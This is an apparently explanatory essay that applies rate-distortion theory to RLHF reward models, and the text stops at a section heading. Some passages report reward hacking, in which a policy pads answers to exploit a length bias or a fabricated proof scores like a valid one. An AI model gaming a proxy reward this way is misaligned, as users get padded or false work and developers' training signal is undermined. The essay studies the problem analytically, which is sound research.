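# Reward models as lossy compressions of human preferences: what rate-distortion theory can and cannot say

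## What does it mean to call a reward model a lossy compression?

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response from an AI system a score representing how good people would find it. Developers build one by showing people pairs of responses and recording which they prefer. They then train another AI system to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score leaves out most of what went into a human judgement, so researchers often describe a reward model as a lossy compression of human preferences, much as a JPEG file is a lossy compression of a photograph.

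Rate-distortion theory is the mathematical theory of lossy compression. Claude Shannon began it in 1948 and put it into its standard form in 1959. Its central result is a formula for the fewest bits that keep the expected error below a chosen level. Whether the formula is relevant to reward models depends on what is being compressed, what it is compressed into, and how the error is measured.

### Making and using a reward model

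*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, from around the time of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for the first step and about 100,000 prompts for each of the other two. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

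A person who picks response A over response B has not supplied a number. The numbers come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952, which assumes that every response i has a hidden score rᵢ and that choices depend only on differences between scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The log odds of preferring i to j equal the difference of their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a simple model of annotators that leads to this formula. Each annotator has a hidden utility for each response, random noise disturbs each utility when the annotator judges, and the annotator picks whichever response comes out higher. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution,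 the result is exactly Bradley-Terry. Lambert calls the formula "not a law of nature" but a useful approximation.

To fit the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters to minimise −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any comparison.

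In the last step the policy could simply chase the highest score, but developers hold it back with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

that is, the log of how much more likely each response has become, averaged over the responses the new policy gives. The policy then maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets how much movement costs. People in the field speak of a KL budget to spend. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that solves the problem exactly: its probability for each response is proportional to the old probability times e^(score/β).

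If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, then with β = 1 the probability of the higher-scoring response rises to 73%, and the divergence is 0.16 bits. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favor become about 22,000 to 1, and the divergence is nearly one bit. These figures are the same whether the extra point came from a better answer or merely a longer one.

A reward model's score is a proxy reward, which developers use in place of the true reward, meaning what people would want on full reflection. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged. Padding answers is a common example. Length is partly informative about quality because thorough answers are often long, so the reward model learns to favor length and the policy learns to pad.

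Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took an incorrect answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and used a language model to expand the correct one to about 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it usually chose the correct answers when they were expanded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against long-windedness, erred in the other direction and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

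Penalising length during policy training can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted four or eight points of reward per hundred tokens (word fragments) while training a small language model. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice results did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

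### Bits, and the fewest that will do

Information theory starts from a random quantity X and the probabilities of its values. Its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is the average number of bits that one needs to record X without any loss. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because most of its flips are no surprise. For a coin with probability p of heads, the usual name for this quantity is binary entropy, h(p).

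Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. It equals I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and H(X) if Y completely determines X. It is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

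Suppose a friend watches a fair coin flip and misreports the result a quarter of the time. The report carries 1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits of information about the flip. Nothing a listener does with the report can increase that amount. This is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

For lossy compression one more ingredient is necessary, a distortion measure d(x, x̂), which states how bad it is to put the reconstruction x̂ in place of the original x. The setting, in the form that Weissman, Celentano and colleagues (2015), in *Lecture 16*, give it, has an encoder that turns a block of N symbols into one of M messages and a decoder that turns the message back into N symbols. The rate is log₂ M divided by N, in bits per symbol. The rate-distortion function is then

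R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all random mappings from X to X̂ with expected distortion at most D.

Shannon's theorem shows that this minimum, R(D), is the lowest rate at which any encoder and decoder can keep the average distortion within D on long blocks.

Suppose the source is a fair coin and the distortion is 1 for a wrong flip and 0 for a right one, so D is the allowed error rate. Then R(D) = 1 − h(D) for D up to one half, and Weissman and colleagues give a short proof. The flip has 1 bit of entropy. Given the reconstruction, the only remaining uncertainty about the flip is whether the reconstruction is wrong. That error has probability at most D, so its entropy is at most h(D), and the reconstruction must carry at least 1 − h(D) bits about the flip. A reconstruction carries exactly that many if it is itself a fair coin and is wrong with probability D whether it shows heads or tails.

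| Error rate allowed (D) | Fewest bits per flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

So half the bits are enough to get 89% of the flips right, but only with codes that work on long blocks of flips. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) considers a simple code that takes flips in pairs, stores the first of each pair and uses it as the guess for both. This code uses half a bit per flip and has an error rate of 25%, compared with the limit of 11%. The paper also shows that no code on blocks of two can do better at this rate.

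A developer compresses one set of human values, not an endless sequence of independent ones, so there may be no scheme that achieves distortion D with only R(D) bits. The other half of the theorem still holds for a single draw from the source, so a description with fewer than R(D) bits must have an expected distortion above D. For reward models, the formula can therefore only give a lower bound on the loss.

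### The pieces of the analogy

The phrase "lossy compression" covers two different comparisons, and they do not have the same source.

| Piece | Coin | Compressing what people value | Compressing a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | a run of flips | the true reward, as one draw from all the forms it might take | a response to a prompt |
| Encoder | the rule from flips to message | labelling and training together | the reward model |
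| Stored description | the message | the parameters of the reward model | the score |
| Decoder | the rule from message to flips | running the network on new responses | whatever acts on the score, usually the policy's training algorithm |
| Distortion | share of flips wrong | gap between score and true reward, or the harm of acting on the score | harm of treating responses with equal scores as equally good |

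The reward model is the compressed file in the first comparison and the program that does the compressing in the second. Writers easily switch between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that proposes a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" about the causes of reward hacking, uses both. Its phrase "lossy mapping of high-dimensional human values" fits the first comparison. Its compression operator fits the second, because it gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally.

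In the second comparison, being lossy is a problem only if the score drops something that people care about. A score can leave out nearly everything else about a response and still be perfect, just as a mark out of ten can be right even though nobody could recover the essay from it. Some researchers compress on purpose. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla study reward models with an added information bottleneck, a constraint on the network's internal representation that should remove irrelevant features and keep the ones that matter for human preferences.

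### Three places where information goes missing

Information can disappear between a person's values and the labels, between the labels and the model's parameters, and between a response and its score. It matters which loss someone means, because a fix for one may not help with another. If the annotator never recorded a judgement, a larger network cannot recover it. A finer rating scale would let the annotator record more, but it doesn't help a network that cannot tell two responses apart.

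*Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". One answer on this scale can carry up to 3 bits, but the usual practice is to reduce it to "chosen" and "rejected", which can carry at most 1 bit. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to restore preference strength by adding a margin between the two scores to the training loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. A label can also carry little information about the true reward but a lot about things unrelated to anyone's considered values. Lambert lists the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the comparison, and adds that preferences drift during and after labelling.

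If a reward model is trained on 100,000 comparisons with one binary label each, the labels hold at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. By the data processing inequality, no network, whatever its size, can extract more information than that from the labels about the people who made them. This limit applies only to information from the labels. A reward model starts as a language model, and its parameters already carry information about human tastes from the text it was trained on. Information theorists call this side information, meaning what the receiver has before the message arrives, and it reduces the number of bits the message must supply.

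Fitting the reward model loses more information. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If the longer answer was also the better one in most training pairs, parameters that track length fit the labels about as well as parameters that track quality.

The third loss occurs each time the finished model scores a response. The network converts the response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer computes the score from it. Two responses with the same embedding therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues compare a reward model's predictions with those of an ideal predictor that gives the exact share of annotators who would prefer each response. They prove that the reward model's shortfall splits into exactly two parts. One comes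 from responses that the embedding merges. The other comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, even if the embedding keeps every response distinct.

Their example has three responses. Two thirds of judgements favour the first over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. An embedding that merges the first and third forces a prediction of 50% between them. It also forces 50% against the second, which loses to the first and beats the third by the same margin. The shortfall is 1 − h(1/3), or about 0.08 bits per comparison, and all of it comes from merging. If a better embedding keeps all three responses apart, their scores still cannot reproduce this cycle, and the best available choice is to give all three the same score. The shortfall is therefore still about 0.08 bits, although none of it now comes from merging.

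### From analogy to theory

Computing the bound for the coin required a probability distribution and a distortion measure, and the rate then determined how small the error could be. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) defines a lossy compression problem by only these two inputs, a fixed source and a distortion function. Treating a reward model the same way would require a probability distribution over what people might value, a rate in bits, and a measure of how bad each error is.

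Many uses of the phrase don't specify a distribution, a rate or a distortion measure. Lambert remarks that reward models "compress complex features in the data", which is a fair description and isn't presented as anything more. Wang and colleagues define a compression operator but none of these three things. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason with written feedback, cites rate-distortion theory for the claim that a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of guidance. The claim is correct, but it doesn't involve distortion. It follows from the definition of entropy, because a variable with two possible values can carry at most one bit about any other variable.

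The error floor depends heavily on the assumed distribution of values, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a person's values consist of a million independent yes-or-no questions, with either answer equally likely, and that distortion is the share of questions the reward model gets wrong. The coin formula then applies, and with 100,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per question, the expected error cannot fall below about 32%. Now suppose that nine people in ten give the same answer to each question, and that the developer already knows the majority answers. The formula for a biased coin is R(D) = h(p) − h(D), where p is the chance of the rarer outcome, so guessing with the majority takes no bits and is wrong only 10% of the time. The same 100,000 bits lower the floor to about 7%, although the labels and the network are unchanged and only the assumption about how much people differ is new.

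The rate is ambiguous until we specify which loss we mean. The rate could be the number of bits in the labels, the number of bits the parameters hold about the true reward, or the number of bits in a score, and these can differ by many orders of magnitude.

The two most obvious distortion measures both fail on simple cases. One is the squared difference between the learned score and the true reward. If the learned score adds ten points to the true reward of every response to some prompt, this measure gives a large error, although the optimal policy under the KL penalty is unchanged. The other is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. If the learned score is ten times the true reward, this error is zero, yet the effect on the policy is the same as cutting β to a tenth, which in the earlier example raised a response's probability from 73% to near certainty. *Support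 sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) instead defines distortion as the loss from the action chosen using the compressed description. By that definition, a description can discard almost everything without error, provided it still separates the situations that call for different actions.

Arumugam and colleagues survey work in which all the inputs are present. An agent has to learn to act in an unknown environment, and its designer writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. That prior is the source. The agent aims to learn a simplified environment in place of the real one, and the distortion is the largest squared difference between the two in the value of any action, assuming the best possible play afterwards. With these choices R(D) is a definite quantity, and there is a theorem about it: over K episodes of H steps each, the reward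 that a certain learning algorithm can expect to lose through not knowing the environment is at most

√(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D,

where Γ is a finite constant. A tolerant designer, with a large D, has fewer bits to collect and pays for it in the second term. The survey also covers models in which the agent's own policy is the channel and the value of its actions plays the part of distortion. There the distortion function shifts as the policy changes, and the authors concede that this no longer quite matches Shannon's problem, in which it stays fixed. Reward models face a similar difficulty, because the responses they have to score change as the policy trains. They also lack the prior. A designer can write one down for a small artificial environment without much trouble, and it is far from clear how anyone would do so for what people value.

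## What does rate-distortion theory say must be discarded?

If someone supplied a prior over what people value, a distortion measure and a budget of bits, rate-distortion theory would give a lower limit on the total error of any description within that budget. It would not usually identify particular values that must be discarded. Which values lose accuracy depends on how much each one varies from person to person and how heavily the distortion measure counts mistakes about it. In some cases the best description gets every value slightly wrong and omits none. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026), an overview of the field, lists "what exactly should we preserve?" as a fundamental question that Shannon's framework leaves unresolved.

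### A thousand equal preferences

Suppose we have 500 bits to record 1,000 independent yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to go either way. The distortion is the share of answers we recover incorrectly. If we store the first 500 answers and guess the rest, we get half the guesses wrong on average, which is 250 errors, or 25%. By the coin formula, the lowest achievable distortion at half a bit per answer is about 11%, or 110 errors.

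A code can come close to this limit by encoding all 1,000 answers together. Before seeing anyone's answers, the designer fills a codebook with 2⁵⁰⁰ sheets of 1,000 random answers and gives a copy to both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder sends the number of the sheet that best matches the person's answers, which takes 500 bits, and the decoder looks up that sheet. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, prove Shannon's theorem with random codebooks of this kind. Nobody could store or search a codebook with 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, so the proof shows that good codes exist without supplying a usable one.

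*Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (Kostina and Verdú, 2011) gives exact formulas for how well such a codebook does. With 1,000 answers and 500 bits, a random codebook contains a sheet with at most 112 errors for about 94% of people. No codebook of that size can keep errors to 111 or fewer for more than about 35% of people. The average error is therefore about 11.2%, close to the long-run limit of 11.0%.

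The errors fall on different questions for different people. Each of the 1,000 preferences is reconstructed correctly for about 89% of people, so the description drops none of them.

This even spread follows from the shape of the formula. If preference i comes back wrong with probability Dᵢ, any code needs at least

Σ [1 − h(Dᵢ)]

bits. The function 1 − h(D) is convex, which means that its graph sags below any straight line between two of its points. For a given average error, the sum is therefore smallest when all the Dᵢ are equal. The plan that stores 500 answers has an error of 0 on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and it uses all 500 bits. An even 25% on every question would need only 189 bits. Even a milder sacrifice is inefficient: a code that gives up on 100 preferences and spends its 500 bits on the other 900 makes at least 133 errors on average, compared with 110.

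A reward model with half the bits it needs doesn't necessarily lose all information about half of what people care about, at least when the preferences are independent and count equally.

### Four unequal aspects

Now suppose a person's values consist of four independent numerical aspects. Each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) across people, and the decoder knows the averages. The variances are 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04. The distortion is the squared error summed over the four aspects, and the budget is 3 bits.

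For a single Gaussian aspect with variance σ², Cover and Thomas derive

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² · 2^(−2R).

The proof resembles the one for the coin. The description needs at least as many bits as the uncertainty it removes. Of all errors with mean square D, a Gaussian error is the most uncertain, so the description must remove at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits of uncertainty. With no bits, the decoder guesses the average, and the expected squared error equals the variance, σ². Each further bit cuts that error to a quarter of its previous value.

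To divide 3 bits among four aspects, consider what a small fraction of a bit, δ, achieves. It reduces an aspect's error by about 1.39 × δ times whatever error remains. The next fraction of a bit should therefore always go to the aspect with the largest remaining error. The errors start at 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04, and the budget runs out as follows:

1. The first bit goes to the first aspect and cuts its error from 4 to 1.
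2. The first and second aspects now both have an error of 1, so they share the next two bits equally. Each gets one, and both errors fall to 0.25.
3. The third aspect also has an error of 0.25 and would be next to share, but no bits remain.

The allocation is 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits, with a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.79.

Information theorists call this procedure reverse water-filling. There is a single level λ, and every aspect with a variance above λ gets enough bits to bring its error down to λ, while the others get none:

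bits for aspect i = ½ log₂(σᵢ²/λ) if σᵢ² > λ, and 0 otherwise.

Cover and Thomas derive the allocation with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. If only the first two aspects get bits, then ½ log₂(4/λ) + ½ log₂(1/λ) = 3, which gives λ = 0.25 and confirms the allocation. The fourth aspect gets no bits until λ falls to 0.04, which requires a budget of about 7 bits.

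Now suppose that errors on the fourth aspect matter 100 times more. Its weighted error starts at 100 × 0.04 = 4, the same as the first aspect's. These two aspects get one bit each from the first two bits, which reduces both weighted errors to 1. The second aspect's error is also 1, so the three aspects split the last bit equally, and each error falls to 2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63. The allocation across the four aspects becomes 1.33, 0.33, 0 and 1.33 bits.

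| Aspect | Variance | Bits, equal weights | Squared error left | Bits, fourth aspect weighted 100 times | Squared error left, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 0.006 |
| Total | 5.29 | 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 1.52 |

The two columns describe the same people and differ only in the distortion measure, but the fourth aspect receives nothing in the first and ties for the largest share in the second. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, say that choosing a distortion measure usually means choosing which aspects of the source are relevant. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), which applies the theory to people teaching one another, also uses the distortion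 function to set which bits get priority.

Giving the fourth aspect a weight of 100 is also equivalent to measuring it in units a tenth the size. Its variance would then be 4, and the original, unweighted calculation would give it 1.33 bits. Lengths or voltages have a natural common unit, but it is hard to see what the common unit would be for honesty and brevity. Until someone chooses one, "the aspect with the smallest variance" has no definite meaning.

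When an aspect gets no bits, the decoder still assigns its average to everyone, so only individual departures from that average are lost. A value that everybody held to the same degree would have zero variance, so it would need no bits and be reconstructed without error. Aspects that do get bits are also pulled towards their averages. In the equal-weight case, the second aspect has a variance of 1 among people but only 0.75 in the reconstruction.

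A designer could still keep the fourth aspect under equal weights. Allocating one bit to it and dividing the other two bits optimally would raise the total error from 0.79 to 1.26. The minimum is the error of the best possible code for the stated measure. Reward models are trained on comparisons, which may not bring them near that minimum, so they may also lose information that the optimal code would have kept.

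### When the aspects are correlated

Human values are unlikely to vary independently. Suppose people differ in how much they want an assistant to be honest and how much they want it to be tactful. Each preference has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so people who care more about one tend to care more about the other. Only 1 bit is available to encode both preferences.

The optimal code replaces honesty and tact with two uncorrelated mixtures, their sum and their difference (each divided by √2 to preserve the scale), which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Reverse water-filling gives the whole bit to the sum, reducing its error to 0.45, and gives the difference nothing until the budget passes about 1.6 bits. The reconstruction preserves part of both values, with an error of about 0.33 each. But it shows everyone caring about honesty exactly as much as about tact, so it no longer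 records who would put honesty first when the two conflict.

Such mixtures are called principal components. They are the directions in which the data vary most, second most and so on, and they are uncorrelated with each other. *Data Compression and Harmonic Analysis* (Donoho, Vetterli and colleagues, 1998) sets out the general method for Gaussian sources, which is to transform the data into these components and then code the ones above the water level. The components depend on the distortion measure as well as on the people. If errors about honesty count four times as much, the stored mixture changes from equal parts to about 4.6 parts honesty to one part tact.

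In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for components of this kind inside reward models. They took 550,000 pairs of responses, subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and found the principal components of the differences. They then tested each of the top hundred components as a scoring rule. For a small reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B, component 9 had the highest accuracy on humour (96%) and tied for the highest on user-friendliness (80%), while component 12 was best at storytelling and linguistic creativity. Components 0 and 8 tied for best on safety. The best component for reasoning was number 32 in order of variance, so a direction with relatively little variance can be the most useful for a particular purpose.

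The test sets for humour and the other fine-grained attributes were small, some with perhaps 80 or 90 examples, and picking the best of a hundred components exaggerates the scores. But luck cannot account for 96%, because the best of a hundred people guessing at random on 80 such pairs would typically get about 64%. A more serious limitation is that these components describe how one network represents responses, not how people's values vary, so a reward model that dropped the low-variance components would not necessarily drop the least important differences between people.

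The procedure also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Donoho and colleagues write that for an arbitrary source, "one does not expect to find any intelligible structure whatsoever" in an ideal code. They doubt, "for purely human reasons", that this pessimism is a useful working hypothesis, and suggest that many expectations from the Gaussian case may still apply to other sources. Whether they would apply to values is an open question, since some values, such as a flat refusal to tolerate something, do not look very Gaussian.

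### One body of values, stored once

A reward model stores one set of values once, rather than a long block of independent draws. The lower limit still applies in this case, but there is no longer a guarantee that some code comes close to it, and the gap can be large.

The best one-bit code for a single Gaussian number records whether it is above or below the average and reconstructs it as 0.80 standard deviations from the average in that direction. Cover and Thomas calculate that this leaves 36% of the variance, whereas the limit is 25%. For the four aspects above, the best code that stores the first aspect in two bits and the second in one has a total error of about 1.12, compared with 0.79. The allocation of 1.33, 0.33, 0 and 1.33 bits has no direct meaning for aspects stored separately, because each must take a whole number of bits. Encoding items together in long blocks helps even if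 they are unrelated, which Cover and Thomas illustrate by saying that an elephant and a chicken are easier to describe together than apart.

How much this matters depends partly on what counts as a draw. If one person's values consisted of 1,000 independent and similar yes-or-no preferences, they would form a block of 1,000, and by the calculation above the penalty would be tiny. The penalty is much larger if values consist of a few big quantities. Information theorists have several results for short blocks and single draws, but each has drawbacks.

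**Finite-blocklength bounds** keep the independent draws but say how many extra bits a block of n needs. Kostina and Verdú show that the rate per symbol is approximately

R(d) + √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε),

where ε is the allowed probability that the distortion exceeds d, V measures how much some outcomes cost to describe compared with others, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian quantity exceeds with probability ε. For fair yes-or-no questions every answer sheet is equally hard to describe, so V is zero. A smaller correction of ½ log₂(n)/n remains, which comes to about 5 bits in total for 1,000 questions.

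The penalty is larger if nine people in ten give the same answer to each question. A 5% error rate then requires 0.183 bits per question in the long run, or 183 bits for 1,000 questions. Keeping the error rate within 5% for all but one person in a hundred requires roughly 70 more bits, because people with unusually many minority answers take more bits to describe. *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources* (2026) refines these estimates, but only for sources that produce independent draws from one fixed distribution.

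One-shot bounds apply to coding a single draw rather than a block. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) proves that a single draw needs at most R + log₂(R + 1) + 5 bits, where R = R(D), if the encoder and decoder share a source of random numbers. *Discrete Layered Entropy, Conditional Compression and a Tighter Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2025) gives a bound of R(D) + 2.01 bits on the average length of the description, provided that the decoder can tell where the description ends. For the four Gaussian aspects with equal weights and a total error of 0.79, R(D) is 3 bits, so the first bound is 10 bits and the second is 5.01. The second bound's overhead of 2.01 bits is about two-thirds of R(D) in this example, but it would be negligible if R(D) were 500 bits.

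*Single-shot lossy compression* (Kostina, 2026) considers a stricter requirement, that the distortion stay within d for practically every draw, not only on average. If R is now the least mutual information that meets this requirement, the entropy of the best description lies between R and R + log₂(R + 1) + 1.44 bits. At R = 500, these bounds are about 10 bits apart. The proof uses a random list of possible reconstructions, and the encoder sends the position of the first one that is close enough. The first match tends to come earlier for common kinds of people, so their descriptions tend to be shorter than those of unusual people.

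These bounds therefore control an average length. That suits a file format, but a reward model has a fixed number of parameters and cannot grow when the values are unusual. The bounds also still require both the source distribution, which Kostina describes as "given a priori", and the distortion measure. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) requires them too, although it replaces R(D) with a related function that describes the one-shot case more tightly.

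Covering numbers don't require a distribution over sources. A covering number is the smallest number of reconstructions such that every possible source lies within distance d of at least one, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed. Donoho and colleagues trace this approach to Andrei Kolmogorov, who called the logarithm ε-entropy. For 1,000 yes-or-no preferences and at most 110 errors, a standard counting argument puts the number of bits between 505 and 513. This is slightly more than the 500 bits needed in the average case, but it guarantees the error limit for every possible person.

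A drawback of covering numbers is that they don't account for probability. If nine in ten people agree on each question, 183 bits per thousand questions are enough for an average error of 5% in the long run. A covering must also serve people who disagree with the majority on every question, so it needs at least 714 bits. The set of possible sources must also be bounded. No finite set of reconstructions comes within a fixed distance of every value a Gaussian variable can take, because those values have no limit.

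Vereshchagin and Vitányi define a rate-distortion curve for an individual object. The rate is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an acceptable reconstruction, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. This fits a single body of values more closely than anything above. They prove that individual curves can take many shapes, many of them very different from Shannon's, although for data from a random source the average is close to his. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the definition can't be used to calculate a rate for a particular person.

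### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Most sources have no neat formula like the one for the coin or the Gaussian. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a numerical method in 1972 that handles any finite source. It needs a list of the possible values of x, their probabilities p(x), a list of possible reconstructions x̂, and a table of the distortions d(x, x̂). It also needs a number λ (unrelated to the water level), which sets how heavily to penalise distortion compared with bits. The steps are:

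1. Guess how often each reconstruction will occur, for example equally often. Call these frequencies r(x̂).
2. For each x, assign probabilities to the reconstructions in proportion to r(x̂) · e^(−λd(x, x̂)), and scale them to add up to 1. This favours reconstructions that are both common and close to x.
3. Work out how often each reconstruction now occurs, by averaging the probabilities from step 2 over p(x). Put the result in place of r(x̂).
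4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Then calculate the average distortion and the mutual information, which give one point on the curve R(D).
5. Change λ and start again to get another point.

Each step either lowers the sum of the bits and λ times the distortion or leaves it unchanged. Cover and Thomas credit Imre Csiszár with proving that the process converges to the true curve. The rule in step 2 has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the negative distortion as the score and λ in place of 1/β.

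As an example, suppose 90% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer has a distortion of 1, and λ = 2.94. If the reconstructions "yes" and "no" each start at a frequency of 50%, the frequency of "no" falls to 14% after the first round, 8.3% after the second and 6.8% after the third, then settles at 5.6%. The error rate is then 5% at 0.183 bits per question, which matches the formula h(0.1) − h(0.05).

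The final table also shows that the errors fall unevenly. The optimal code turns about 47% of the "no" answers into "yes", but only 0.3% of the "yes" answers into "no". It therefore loses nearly half of the minority's answers even though its average error is only 5%. This happens because the distortion measure treats both mistakes as equally bad, and "yes" is usually the right guess. A measure that penalised lost minority answers more heavily would produce a different code.

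The algorithm cannot run on human values because nobody has the list of possible values, their probabilities or the table of distortions. The table would also be too large, since a thousand yes-or-no preferences have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations and each would need a row and a column. The worked examples could treat each question separately because the preferences were independent, but this is not possible in general when preferences are correlated. If values are continuous, no finite table can list them. Chen (2023), in *Abstractions and Efficient Representations via Rate Distortion Theory*, notes that the method is exact for finite codes and calls the general continuous case an open problem.

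Someone could run the algorithm on a survey of ten yes-or-no questions. The survey has 1,024 possible answer sheets, so the distortion table would have about a million entries, which an ordinary laptop can handle. With enough respondents to estimate how often each answer sheet occurs, and a decision about how bad each error is, the algorithm would give a rate-distortion curve. The curve would describe only answers to those ten questions, and it would not show how to build a compressor that reaches it.

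## How much is lost before the reward model is trained?

Information theory can treat each person who labels data for a reward model as a noisy channel, with values as input and labels as output. A channel's capacity is the most information it can pass on per use. For a choice between two responses, the capacity is at most 1 bit, and the rate at which raters disagree suggests that it is often less than half a bit.

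### What one comparison carries

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the contractors who labelled its training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group of contractors, who labelled none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Converting agreement into bits requires an assumption about why raters disagree. The simplest is that every pair has a right answer, and that each rater misreports it with the same probability e, independently of the other raters and whichever answer is right. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

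agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

An agreement rate of 72.6% gives an error rate e of about 16%. The rater is then like the friend who misreports a coin flip, so each label carries at most 1 − h(0.164) ≈ 0.36 bits about the right answer, and less if the answer was partly predictable beforehand. For the second group, e is about 13% and the limit is 0.44 bits.

Newer studies report lower agreement, though on different tasks. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions, four annotators judged each pair of responses, and their agreement averaged 67.0%. That figure compares each annotator with the other three, so the formula above does not apply exactly. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Under the same assumptions as before, each rater errs about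 33% of the time and a label carries at most 0.09 bits.

Small changes to the assumptions behind these conversions matter. Suppose that 45% of InstructGPT's pairs were so clear that nobody got them wrong, and that raters chose at random on the other 55%. Agreement would still be 72.6%. On average, a label would give 0.45 bits to someone who could tell which pairs were clear, but only 0.15 bits to someone who could not.

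The assumption of independent errors is more worrying. If every rater prefers the longer answer, the formula gives a full bit per label even if length has nothing to do with quality. Agreement measures how well one rater's label predicts another's, which may have little to do with the true reward. The formula can also underestimate the information in a label, because it counts disagreement as noise even when two raters want different things from an assistant and both report their preferences perfectly.

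InstructGPT's comparisons also overlapped. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI turned each ranking into all the comparisons it implied, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, or 0.76 bits per comparison. For nine responses the limit is 18.5 bits, or 0.51 per comparison. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate data. The paper gives 33,000 training prompts for the reward model, well below the 100,000 in Lambert's account. Even with perfect raters, 33,000 rankings would hold at most 19 kilobytes if each covered four responses, or 76 kilobytes if each covered nine.

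### An error floor at any rate

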